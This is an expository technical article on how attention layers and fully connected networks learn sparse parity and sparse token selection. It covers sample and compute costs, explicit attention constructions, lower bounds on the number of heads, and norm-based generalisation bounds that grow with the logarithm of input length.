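# Sparse variable creation and sparse parity: how attention and fully connected networks compare

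## The learning problems and the costs being compared

Sparse variable creation means condensing a few relevant items from a long input into one small internal quantity that later parts of a neural network can use. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) coined the term and argued that attention layers are suited to this task. Attention layers are the distinctive part of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Fully connected networks, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), are older and simpler. Both are formulas with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually means gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on some labelled examples, works out how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction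 that lowers it.

Researchers who ask whether attention learns more efficiently than a fully connected network often use artificial problems in which nearly all of the input is irrelevant, because they can count exactly how much a learner has to find out. The answer depends heavily on which problem they choose and how they define efficiency.

### A hidden subset and a named subset

In one kind of problem, each input is a string of $T$ random bits and the label depends on only $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $T$. The set $S$ of relevant positions is the same in every example, but the learner doesn't know it. Suppose $T = 8$ and $S = \{2, 3, 7\}$. In the input 01101001 the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 0. If the rule is AND, the label is 0, because one of the three bits is 0. If the rule is parity, the label is 1 when the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd. Here there are two,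 so the label is again 0. AND and parity are two of the $2^{2^k}$ possible rules on $k$ bits (256 of them for $k = 3$).

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) compare sparse parity to a light bulb wired to $k$ of $T$ switches, where flipping any one of the $k$ always toggles the bulb. The learner sees random settings of all the switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches are wired to it.

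The choice of rule matters a great deal. A three-way AND leaves a clue at each relevant position: when a relevant bit is 1 the label is 1 in a quarter of examples, and when it is 0 the label is never 1. Parity leaves no such clue. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity becomes a product,

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i ,$$

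and point out that any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs. A learner who guesses positions 2, 3 and 6 in the example above is right half of the time, exactly as often as one who guesses three wrong positions. Being nearly right earns nothing.

In the other kind of problem, each input states which positions matter. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, introduced a version in which every position carries a data vector and its own list of $k$ positions, and the network must output, at every position, the average of the listed vectors. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, cut this down to one list per input. Their inputs consist of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each a vector of $d$ random Gaussian numbers, plus a random subset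 $y$ of $k$ positions, and the target is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in y} x_j .$$

With $T = 100$ and $d = 1$, an input might list positions 4, 17 and 90. If the tokens at those positions are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6, the right answer is their average, 0.4, whatever the other 97 tokens contain. The next input might list positions 8, 31 and 55. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) later replaced the average with a general function of the listed tokens. They assume that a small network can compute this function well enough, so most of the difficulty is in retrieving the right tokens.

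With a hidden subset, training has to discover $S$ once, and the network can then store it in its weights and ignore the other $T - k$ positions. A named subset doesn't have to be discovered, but the trained network must handle any possible subset, and there are 161,700 of them when $T = 100$ and $k = 3$. An architecture could therefore do well on one problem and badly on the other, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

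### How each network reads its input

A fully connected network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = u^\top \sigma(Wx + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has $m$ rows, one for each neuron, and $T$ columns, one for each input coordinate. Each neuron multiplies every coordinate by a separate weight, sums the results, adds a constant from $b$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ (often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). The vector $u$ then combines the neurons into one output. For token problems, Wang and colleagues lay the tokens end to end and append the $k$ named positions, so $W$ has $Td + k$ columns.

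*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives a typical case, in which a network of 1,000 neurons has to learn a hidden parity on $k = 3$ of $T = 40$ bits. The first layer has 40,000 weights, and only 3,000 of them connect to a relevant bit. The columns of $W$ are not tied to each other, so training the weights for coordinate 17 does not directly help with coordinate 18.

An attention head applies the same weights at every position. Write $z_j$ for the vector held at position $j$ and $z_{\text{query}}$ for the vector that expresses what the head is looking for. The head gives each position a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. Its output is the weighted average:

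$$a_j = \frac{\exp(z_j^\top A\, z_{\text{query}})}{\sum_{l=1}^{T} \exp(z_l^\top A\, z_{\text{query}})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j V z_j .$$

Training adjusts the matrices $A$ and $V$. In practical Transformers, $A$ is a product of two matrices, the "key" and "query" matrices, which Wang and colleagues merge to simplify the analysis. The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. If $T = 100$ and three positions score 10 while the others score 0, the three share 99.85 percent of the weight equally, and the output is nearly their average.

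No entry of $A$ or $V$ belongs to a particular position. If the input grows from 100 tokens to 200, the fully connected layer needs $100d$ new columns, while the attention head can keep the same matrices, provided the vectors $z_j$ do not have to get longer.

### Telling positions apart

Whether they have to get longer depends on how token positions are encoded. A weighted average does not record order, so shuffling the tokens does not change the output of the head described so far. The usual remedy is a positional encoding, a vector $e_j$ attached to the token at position $j$. The obvious choice is one-hot encoding, in which $e_j$ has a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. These vectors are exactly orthogonal (the inner product of any two is zero), so the head can single out one position without disturbing the rest. But each vector has length $T$, so the matrix $A$ has at least $T^2$ entries,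 which eliminates the saving.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can be far shorter. Let every entry of $e_j$ be $+1/\sqrt{p}$ or $-1/\sqrt{p}$ at random, where $p$ is the length of the encoding. Each vector then has length one, and the inner product of two of them is an average of $p$ random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it exceeds $\delta$ in size with probability at most $2\exp(-p\delta^2/2)$. There are fewer than $T^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair at all exceeds $\delta$ is below

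$$T^2 \exp(-p\delta^2/2),$$

and this is less than 1 once $p$ passes $4 \ln T / \delta^2$. A suitable set of vectors must therefore exist. With $\delta = 1/2$, the tolerance that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues adopt, 111 dimensions are enough for a thousand positions and 222 for a million. Squaring the number of positions only doubles the length.

Naming a whole subset takes more dimensions than naming one position. The query should have an inner product of 1 with each of the $k$ named encodings and a clearly smaller one with all the rest, but adding up $k$ encodings also adds up $k$ small errors. Sanford and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to show that about $k \log T / \delta^2$ dimensions suffice. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues instead place the $k$ encodings side by side and use at least $k$ heads. Because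 the constants matter at small sizes, the logarithmic scaling saves many dimensions only on longer inputs. Wang and colleagues ran their experiment with $T = 200$, $k = 3$ and encodings of length 170, while one-hot encodings would have length 200.

In their lower bounds, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues let the competing architectures preprocess the list in any way, which addresses the concern that such a convenient encoding already does the computation meant for the attention head. They also expect that the earlier layers of a Transformer would learn such encodings in practice.

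When the subset $S$ is hidden, there is no list of its members to encode. Edelman and colleagues (2021) form each token by adding a vector for the bit's value to a vector for its position, and they use an extra, constant token as the query. The weights therefore have to encode which positions are in $S$. They consider both fixed and learned position vectors, but a learned table has a row for every position, so the number of parameters again grows in proportion to $T$.

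### Four costs

At least four quantities can measure how efficiently a network learns. The first is the sample complexity, which is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given accuracy. The second is the number of training steps, or updates to the weights. The third is the size of the network, measured by its number of parameters. Many theorems use width instead, which means the number of neurons in a layer or, for attention, the length of the vector at each position. The fourth is total arithmetic, which is roughly the number of operations per example, times the examples per step, times the steps, times the number of runs if some fail and training has to restart.

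The number of training steps and the number of examples are easy to confuse because they often rise together. If every step uses a fresh batch of $B$ examples, then $t$ steps use $tB$ examples, so a learner that needs more steps also needs more data. When training reuses a fixed data set, the number of steps can grow without adding new examples. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained MLPs and Transformers on noisy parities and found that, under a fixed training budget, giving a Transformer more distinct examples could lower its final accuracy. Accuracy on the training data showed that the larger data set had slowed the optimisation. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Paren scaled the budget with the data.

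Width is also a poor guide to the number of parameters. Barak and colleagues note that $k$ ReLU neurons are enough to express a parity of $k$ hidden bits, but each of those neurons has $T$ weights. A network with few parameters can also require a lot of arithmetic. An attention head with a single query computes $T$ scores per input however few weights it has, and a full Transformer layer, where every position has its own query, computes $T^2$ scores.

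Results that all seem to favour Transformers may be about different things. Sanford and colleagues prove results about how large a network must be for suitable weights to exist. Wang and colleagues also consider training steps, but they use the population gradient, an average over the whole data distribution, which amounts to assuming unlimited examples. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues count examples and allow unlimited computation. The 2021 bound of Edelman and colleagues also concerns examples. It shows that the number of examples attention needs grows at most logarithmically with $T$, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the solution.

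More of one resource can also make up for less of another. Edelman and colleagues (2023) show that fully connected networks can learn hidden parities with different mixtures of data, width, training time and luck, and that a wider network can often learn from fewer examples. A claim that an architecture needs a certain number of examples is therefore incomplete unless it includes the network's size and training time.

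### One subset among 166 million

A small calculation shows how far apart the costs can be. Take a hidden parity with $T = 1000$ and $k = 3$. The number of possible subsets is

$$\binom{1000}{3} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000 .$$

A binary label carries at most one bit of information, so $n$ labels can distinguish at most $2^n$ subsets. The number of possible subsets here is between $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) and $2^{28}$ (about 268 million), so no method can be guaranteed to identify $S$ from fewer than 28 labels. In general, the minimum is about $k \log_2 T$.

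For parity, a learner needs slightly more examples than the minimum. A wrong subset predicts the label of a random example correctly half of the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 28 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets left is 0.62. After 40, it is 0.00015, so the probability that only the true subset is left is above 99.98 percent. Doubling the input to 2,000 bits requires three more examples.

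The simplest way to find the right subset from those 40 examples is to test every subset against them. A wrong subset fails after two examples on average, so the search takes about 330 million tests, which a laptop can manage. With $k = 10$, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets. Ninety examples would still almost certainly be enough to identify the right one, but at a billion subsets a second the search would take around eight million years.

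AND needs more data than parity but hardly any search. A three-way AND is true in only an eighth of random examples, so its labels carry less information than parity labels do. But a learner can check each position separately, without considering combinations. It can collect 20 examples with label 1, which takes about 160 examples in all, and keep the positions that equal 1 in every one of them. The expected number of irrelevant positions left from the original thousand is below 0.001.

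There are cleverer methods for parity, but they are still slow or need more examples and memory. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) gives the best running time then known with about $k \log T$ examples as roughly $T^{k/2}$, which is $10^{15}$ for $k = 10$, and describes finding a polynomial-time method that uses so few examples as a long-standing open problem. A learner with more examples can treat each one as a linear equation in $T$ unknowns, using arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$, and solve the system by Gaussian elimination. According to *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), this takes about $T$ examples and on the order of $T^2$ bits of memory, here about a thousand examples and a million bits. Its running time is polynomial in $T$ for any $k$.

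This shortcut works only if every label is correct. Barak and colleagues report that if even a small fraction of the labels are randomly wrong, researchers believe the computation must grow like $T$ to a power proportional to $k$, and that a similar lower bound has been proven for gradient descent on noisy averages.

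## How an attention layer condenses a few relevant inputs into one variable

Finding a hidden subset can take an enormous amount of computation, but once the subset is known, it is easy to write down attention weights that use it. Edelman and colleagues did this in 2021 for functions of $k$ hidden bits. In their construction, an attention head averages the relevant bits and a small feedforward network computes the label from the average. This proves that suitable weights exist, but doesn't show whether training finds them.

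### Selecting and averaging the relevant bits

Write $v_j$ for the position vector in each token and $E_0$ or $E_1$ for the bit vector added to it. Suppose for now that all these vectors have length one and are exactly orthogonal. The matrix $A$ turns the constant query token into a multiple of the sum of the relevant encodings:

$$A\, z_{\text{query}} = R \sum_{i \in S} v_i .$$

The score of position $j$ is the inner product of its token with this vector, so it is $R$ if $j$ belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise. The bit itself has no effect on the score, because $E_0$ and $E_1$ are orthogonal to every position vector. Softmax then gives each relevant position the weight

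$$\frac{e^R}{k e^R + T - k}$$

and each irrelevant position a weight $e^R$ times smaller. (The query token also gets a little weight, too little to affect the figures below.)

The matrix $V$ ignores the position and reads only the bit, as $+1$ for a 0 and $-1$ for a 1. Let $r$ be the number of ones among the relevant bits. If the relevant positions held all of the weight, the output of the head would be

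$$\frac{(k - r) - r}{k} = 1 - \frac{2r}{k} .$$

This single number is the sparse variable. Later layers can use it without going back to the $T$ original bits.

### How large the score gap must be

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so a little of the irrelevant bits always leaks into the average. Setting the combined weight of the relevant positions to 99 percent and solving for $R$ gives

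$$R = \ln \frac{99\,(T - k)}{k} .$$

For $k = 3$, the required gap is about 10.4 at $T = 1000$ and 17.3 at $T = 1{,}000{,}000$. Making the input a thousand times longer adds only $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, to the gap. With a gap of 10.4 at $T = 1000$, each relevant position gets 33 percent of the weight, and each of the 997 irrelevant positions gets about 0.001 percent.

With three relevant bits, the average is close to one of four values:

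| Ones among the three bits | Average | AND | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 1% of the attention weight leaks to irrelevant inputs, the output moves by at most 0.02. Neighbouring values of the three-bit average are 0.67 apart, so the output still determines how many of the three bits are ones. AND is true when the average is below −2/3, and OR is true when it is below 2/3.

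Parity needs more than a threshold, because the label switches back and forth as the count rises. A few ReLU neurons are enough. Rescale the average to recover the count, $r = 3(1 - \text{average})/2$, and compute

$$r - 2\,\text{ReLU}(r - 1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(r - 2) .$$

This gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The leak shifts the result by at most 0.03, so rounding to the nearer label corrects it. Edelman and colleagues use a somewhat larger network whose output is flat around each possible value of the average, so small errors in the average don't change it. The network has two hidden layers, of $4(k+1)$ and $2(k+1)$ neurons, or 16 and 8 for $k = 3$.

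The possible averages are $2/k$ apart, so the leak must shrink as $k$ grows. Edelman and colleagues allow an error of a quarter of this spacing. With exactly orthogonal encodings, this tolerance gives a gap of $R = \ln(4Tk)$. For $k = 3$ and $T = 1000$, the gap is 9.4, a little less than the 10.4 above because the tolerance is wider.

Encodings much shorter than $T$ cannot all be exactly orthogonal, and this matters more for averaging than for selecting. Suppose small overlaps between encodings raise the score of one relevant position by 5 percent, from 10 to 10.5. Its weight becomes $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times that of the other relevant positions, and the average no longer depends only on the count. The overlaps must therefore be small compared with $1/R$. The version of the construction with learned encodings avoids this problem because every relevant position has the same encoding and every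 irrelevant position has the zero vector, so all the relevant scores are exactly equal.

### The size of the weights

Edelman and colleagues track the size of the weights because their bound on the number of examples depends on it. They measure it with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the construction for AND and OR, only the query matrix's norm grows with the input length $T$, and it grows like $\log(Tk)$. The key matrix has norm at most $k$, and the remaining attention matrices have norms at most 2.

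The same attention weights can compute any other function of the count, including parity, when combined with a feedforward network whose norms are polynomial in $k$. No weight in that network has to exceed $4k^2$.

An arbitrary function of $k$ bits requires a larger network. A rule such as "the first relevant bit is 1 and the third is 0" depends on which bits are ones, so knowing the number of ones is not enough. Edelman and colleagues therefore use $k$ heads. Each head selects one relevant position, and together they pass $k$ separate values of $+1$ or $-1$ to the feedforward network, which stores a label for each of the $2^k$ patterns. Its layers have $4k \cdot 2^k$ and $2 \cdot 2^k$ neurons, which is 96 and 16 for $k = 3$, but 40,960 and 2,048 for $k = 10$.

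The norms of this network grow like $2^k$ times a polynomial in $k$. The exponential factor comes from the number of neurons, while the individual weights stay small. Edelman and colleagues therefore intend the construction for $k$ far below $\log T$, where one layer acts like a single logic gate that later layers can combine with others. Once $k$ reaches $\log_2 T$, the lookup table has as many entries as the input has positions.

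Using $k$ heads for an arbitrary function is convenient but not necessary. A single head could give three relevant positions weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, by making successive scores differ by $\ln 2$. The weighted average would then take eight different values, one for each pattern. This requires more precision, because the values are only $2/(2^k - 1)$ apart, or about 0.002 for $k = 10$. With separate heads, any two patterns differ by 2 in at least one output. Edelman and colleagues also use a single head, but with a different encoding, in which a position's vector is present in the input only when its bit is 1.

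### How many heads a layer needs

The number of heads depends on the target and on what follows the attention layer:

| Target | What follows attention | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| AND or OR of $k$ hidden bits | A threshold | 1 |
| Parity of $k$ hidden bits | A threshold | Exactly $k$ |
| Parity of $k$ hidden bits | A feedforward network | 1 |
| Average of $k$ named tokens | Nothing | 1 |
| Sum of the squared lengths of $k$ named tokens | A feedforward network | On the order of $k$, if $d$ is much larger than $k$ |

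In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved the result for parity with only a threshold. Their layer adds up the outputs of its heads and takes the sign of a linear function of the sum as the label.

The smallest case, one head and two bits, shows why a single head fails. The head's contribution to the decision is a fraction $N(x_1, x_2)/D(x_1, x_2)$. The denominator is the sum of the exponentiated scores, so it is positive and only $N$ affects the sign. Each token contributes one term to $N$, and each term depends on at most one bit. It follows that

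$$N(0,0) + N(1,1) = N(0,1) + N(1,0) ,$$

because every term appears equally often on both sides. But XOR, the parity of two bits, requires $N$ to be negative for both inputs on the right and zero or positive for both inputs on the left. The two sides cannot then be equal.

With $H$ heads, the decision depends on a sum of $H$ fractions. Multiplying by all the denominators doesn't change its sign and produces a sum of products, each with $H$ factors. Every factor depends on at most one bit, so if $H$ is less than $k$, each product is unaffected by at least one of the $k$ bits. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the product. If we add the whole expression over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd parity, every product therefore cancels and the total is zero. But if the layer computed parity correctly, no input would contribute a negative amount and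 some would contribute a positive amount, so the total couldn't be zero.

The argument holds for vectors of any length and any numerical precision, so increasing either cannot compensate for having too few heads. Rajaraman and colleagues state it for inputs of exactly $k$ bits, but it also applies to $k$ hidden bits among $T$, because when the other bits are fixed at zero, their tokens add only constants to the numerators and denominators.

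They also show that $k$ heads are enough. In their construction a token's weight depends on its bit: before normalisation, head $j$ gives a weight of $j/k$ to each 0 and $1 + j/k$ to each 1. With $r$ ones, these weights add up to $r + j$, so each head divides by a different function of the count. For $k = 3$, suitable value matrices make the three contributions add up to

$$-\frac{(r - \tfrac12)(r - \tfrac32)(r - \tfrac52)}{(r+1)(r+2)(r+3)} .$$

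The numerator changes sign each time the number of ones increases by one. The result is 0.3125 for no ones, −0.0156 for one, 0.0063 for two and −0.0156 for three, so its sign gives the parity. The margins are much narrower than in the construction with a feedforward network.

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general rule that gives the same count for parity. When the label depends only on the number of ones, the number of heads required equals the number of times the label changes as the number of ones rises from zero to its maximum. AND and OR change once, so they need one head. "Exactly one of three bits is 1" changes twice and needs two heads, while parity changes at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived this rule and most of the paper's other theorems from a single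 prompt in about nine and a half hours, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

For functions that do not depend only on the count, Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the number of heads must be at least the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the label. This bound is not always exact, and they give a ten-bit function with degree 2 that needs at least three heads. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^k$ heads are enough for any function of $k$ bits, and that almost every such function needs at least on the order of $2^k/k^2$. Without a feedforward network, the number of heads must therefore grow exponentially with $k$ for almost every function.

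Named tokens can require several heads even when a feedforward network follows, because a token may contain more than one bit. If two tokens each hold one number, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same average, but their squares add up to 2 and 4. If a head passes on only the average, no later network can recover the sum of squares. Parity doesn't have this problem when each token holds one bit, because the average of the bits determines how many are 1, which determines the parity.

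Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for tokens of $d$ Gaussian numbers. Their target is the sum of the squared lengths of the $k$ named tokens, centred and scaled so that its variance is of order one. For a suitable distribution of the lists, a layer with $H$ heads has a mean squared error of at least

$$1 - \frac{(k + d)\,H}{kd} ,$$

whatever its weights and however large its feedforward network. With $k = 3$ and $d = 300$, the error is at least 0.66 for one head and 0.33 for two. With three heads the bound drops below zero and rules nothing out. It also rules nothing out when $d = 1$. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues obtain a minimum of $k$ heads for every $d$, but only under additional restrictions on the matrix $A$.

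One head is enough when the target is the average of the tokens, because a head computes an average. The lower bound also assumes that attention reads the raw tokens. If an earlier layer had computed the squared length of each token, the target would be a rescaled average of those values, and one head would again be enough.

### Why limits on full-length parity do not rule out sparse parity

Several theorems show that Transformers have trouble with parity, but they concern the parity of all $T$ bits. The best known is Michael Hahn's (2020). Chiang and Cholak (2022) explain in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that changing one input symbol changes the output of a given Transformer by at most a constant divided by $T$. The basic reason is that if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, no position can hold more than a constant divided by $T$ of the softmax weight.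 Flipping any one bit reverses the parity, so on long inputs the network's outputs for odd and even strings must be nearly the same. The network could still classify every string correctly, but with a confidence close to one half.

Chiang and Cholak construct a two-layer Transformer, with vectors of only nine numbers, that computes full parity correctly at every length. Its first attention layer weights all positions equally and so computes the fraction of ones. A feedforward network then uses this fraction to mark the position whose index equals the number of ones. In the second attention layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

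They implemented this network and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the margin is tiny. For a sequence of even length $n$, including the query token, the final score is at most $2/n^2$ in size. At $n = 1000$, the predicted probability therefore differs from one half by no more than 0.0000005. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard variance, can amplify the margin to any desired confidence, but only if the formula omits the small constant usually added for numerical stability.

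In sparse parity, a relevant bit has a weight of about $1/k$ instead of $1/T$. Flipping it moves the average by $2/k$, which is 0.67 for $k = 3$ at any input length. If all 1,000 bits of an input were relevant, the same flip would move the average by only 0.002.

Hahn's result still applies to a sparse parity if the weights stay fixed while the input grows. A head with a score gap of 10.4 puts 99 percent of its weight on three relevant positions at $T = 1000$, but only 9 percent at $T = 1{,}000{,}000$. Edelman and colleagues' construction avoids this by choosing $R$ for a given $T$, so that the gap grows with $\log T$. Chiang and Cholak use a similar remedy for strings whose label is their first bit, which is a sparse parity with $k = 1$. They multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the length, and find that this helps trained Transformers handle strings longer than those in their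 training data.

Rajaraman and colleagues describe two further lower bounds from 2026. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved that no fixed one-layer softmax Transformer can compute full parity, even with a feedforward network. Hsu proved that if a rational function of degree $p$ computes the label from the heads' outputs, the number of heads times $p$ must be at least $T/4$. With a linear readout, the number of heads must therefore grow in proportion to the number of bits in the parity. A sparse parity has $k$ bits, and the $k$ heads used by Rajaraman and colleagues suffice for any input length.

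The one-head construction is also consistent with these bounds. If all $T$ bits were relevant, its feedforward network would need $4(T+1)$ neurons in the first hidden layer and $2(T+1)$ in the second, so its size would grow with $T$. With three relevant bits, it needs 16 and 8 neurons at every input length.

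## Why the sample cost of attention can grow only with the logarithm of input length

The weights from the previous section pick out the right positions, but some of the attention layer's infinitely many other settings might fit the training examples by luck while relying on irrelevant bits. The more freedom a network has, the more examples a learner needs to rule such settings out. Edelman and colleagues proved that if an attention head's weights have limited size, this freedom grows only with the logarithm of the input length $T$.

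### From counting functions to covering them

The quantity to control is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average error on $m$ training examples and its average error on new examples from the same source. Take a single function chosen in advance, with errors between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its gap exceeds $t$ is at most $2\exp(-2mt^2)$. But a learner picks its function after seeing the data, so a guarantee has to hold for every function it might pick. With $N$ candidates the probabilities add up to at most $2N\exp(-2mt^2)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every candidate therefore has a gap of at most

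$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Only the logarithm of $N$ matters. There are 166,167,000 three-way ANDs on 1,000 bits, and about 1,210 examples are enough to keep all their gaps below 0.1 with 99 percent probability. On 2,000 bits there are eight times as many ANDs, and the requirement rises to about 1,315. (Both figures are far above the 40 examples that identify a noiseless parity, because this guarantee also holds when the labels are noisy and no candidate fits them.)

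An attention head has continuous weights, so $N$ is infinite. But two weight settings that give nearly the same outputs on all the training inputs also have nearly the same training errors, so one can stand in for the other. A cover at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a finite list of functions such that, for every function in the class, some function on the list differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ on every training input. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. For the functions $f(x) = wx$ with $w$ and $x$ between −1 and 1, the ten slopes −0.9, −0.7, ..., 0.9 form a cover at tolerance 0.1.

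Replacing $N$ with the covering number takes some care, because the list depends on the training inputs and so is not chosen in advance. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe the standard method, which uses the Rademacher complexity. This measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training inputs, and therefore how well they can fit noise.

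A coarser tolerance shortens the list but worsens the approximation. If the logarithm of the covering number at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at most $C/\varepsilon^2$, the best single tolerance gives a gap of about $(C/m)^{1/4}$. Dudley's method of combining lists at many tolerances improves this to about $\sqrt{C/m}$, up to a factor logarithmic in $m$. The number of examples needed for a given gap is then roughly proportional to $C$, which measures the capacity of the class. It remains to show that $C$ grows like $\log T$.

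### Why a million small changes in the scores do not add up

Suppose a small change to the matrix $A$ moves the score of position $j$ by $\Delta_j$, and that no score moves by more than $\eta$. To first order, the softmax weight of position $j$ changes by

$$a_j \Big( \Delta_j - \sum_{l=1}^{T} a_l \Delta_l \Big) .$$

The bracket is the difference between one score's change and the weighted average change. Neither exceeds $\eta$ in size, so the bracket is at most $2\eta$. Since the weights $a_j$ sum to one, the total change over all positions is also at most $2\eta$. Applying this repeatedly along the path from the old scores $s$ to the new scores $s'$ gives the exact inequality

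$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} |a'_j - a_j| \le 2 \max_j |s'_j - s_j| .$$

The largest change in any score limits the total change in the attention weights, regardless of input length. If each of a million scores changes by 0.01, the changes add up to 10,000, but the attention weights change by at most 0.02 in total. In their conference slides, Edelman and colleagues call this property of softmax crucial to the generalisation result.

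It is therefore enough to approximate every score to within a fixed tolerance. The $m$ training examples contain $mT$ tokens, and the score of a token $z$ is its inner product with the vector $u = A z_{\text{query}}$. If the query is constant, as in the construction for hidden subsets, the same $u$ applies to every token. The problem is then to cover linear functions on $n = mT$ points.

Linear functions have small covers, and an elementary argument shows why. Let the tokens have length at most 1 and $u$ have length at most $U$. Start with the zero vector as an approximation to $u$. If the approximation is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on some token $x$, add or subtract $\varepsilon x$, whichever reduces the error. With $r$ for the difference between $u$ and the approximation, and the sign chosen so that $r^\top x$ is positive,

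$$\|r - \varepsilon x\|^2 \le \|r\|^2 - 2\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^2 = \|r\|^2 - \varepsilon^2 .$$

The squared distance starts at no more than $U^2$ and falls by at least $\varepsilon^2$ with each correction, so there can be at most $U^2/\varepsilon^2$ corrections. The final approximation depends only on which token and which sign each correction used. At each stage there are $2n$ possible corrections, plus the option of stopping, so the number of different approximations is at most $(2n+1)^{U^2/\varepsilon^2}$. The logarithm of the covering number is then at most

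$$\frac{U^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln(2mT + 1) .$$

With 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is 14.5. Doubling the input length raises it to 15.2. The number of points doubles, but the only effect is that the token for each correction is chosen from twice as many.

### The bounds for one head and for several layers

The matrix $V$, which turns tokens into the values that a head averages, also needs a cover. For matrices, Edelman and colleagues use a lemma of the same form, in which the $(2,1)$-norm $\|V\|_{2,1}$ replaces $U$. This norm is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows. It is small if only a few rows contain large entries.

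Errors in the values don't accumulate with $T$ either, because the head averages them. If every score is correct to within $\eta$ and every value to within $\varepsilon'$, the output of the head is correct to within $2\|V\|\eta + \varepsilon'$. Here $\|V\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $V$ can lengthen a vector. Dividing the total tolerance $\varepsilon$ between the two sources of error in the best way gives the one-head bound. For tokens of length at most 1, and without the factor for the activation function that follows the head, the logarithm of the covering number is at most a constant times

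$$\frac{\big( \|V\|_{2,1}^{2/3} + (\|A\|_{2,1}\,\|V\|)^{2/3} \big)^3}{\varepsilon^2}\, \log(mT) ,$$

apart from logarithms of quantities other than $m$ and $T$. The first term is the cost of covering the values. The second is the cost of covering the scores, and it contains $\|V\|$ because a wrong score does more damage when the values are large. The fraction without $\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by the logarithm, is the capacity $C$. When the second term dominates, doubling the size of $A$ quadruples the number of examples required, which is a far greater effect than doubling the input.

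For a layer that includes a feedforward network, the slides of Edelman and colleagues put the generalisation gap at no more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{poly}(\text{weight norms}) \cdot \log T}{m}}$$

with 99 percent probability, for any bounded data distribution. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples.

The bound depends on the token dimension $d$ only through a logarithm. According to the slides, the bound in the first draft depended on $d$ itself, which would have been a serious weakness. With one-hot positional encodings, $d$ is at least the input length $T$, so a bound proportional to $d$ would grow at least linearly with $T$.

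Depth is harder to control. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, summarise the multi-layer bound of Edelman and colleagues. For $L$ layers, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{C_{2,1}\, C_{\text{layer}}^{L}\, L^{3/2}}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

$C_{2,1}$ is the largest $(2,1)$-norm allowed for any weight matrix. $C_{\text{layer}}$ is the largest factor by which one layer can magnify a small error in its input, and it depends on the spectral norms and the activation function. An error in the first layer passes through all the later ones, so these factors multiply. With $C_{\text{layer}} = 2$ and 12 layers, the product is 4,096. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the gap's numerator, so it rises nearly 17-million-fold. If $C_{\text{layer}}$ is at most 1, the exponential growth with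 depth disappears.

### What the guarantee assumes

The norms in these bounds can depend on $T$. In the construction for hidden bits, the norm of the query matrix grows like $\log(Tk)$, and the required number of examples scales with the square of this norm times $\log(mT)$. With $k = 3$ and around 10,000 examples, going from a thousand bits to a million multiplies the required number of examples by about 5. The growth is a power of the logarithm, which is much slower than the growth in length.

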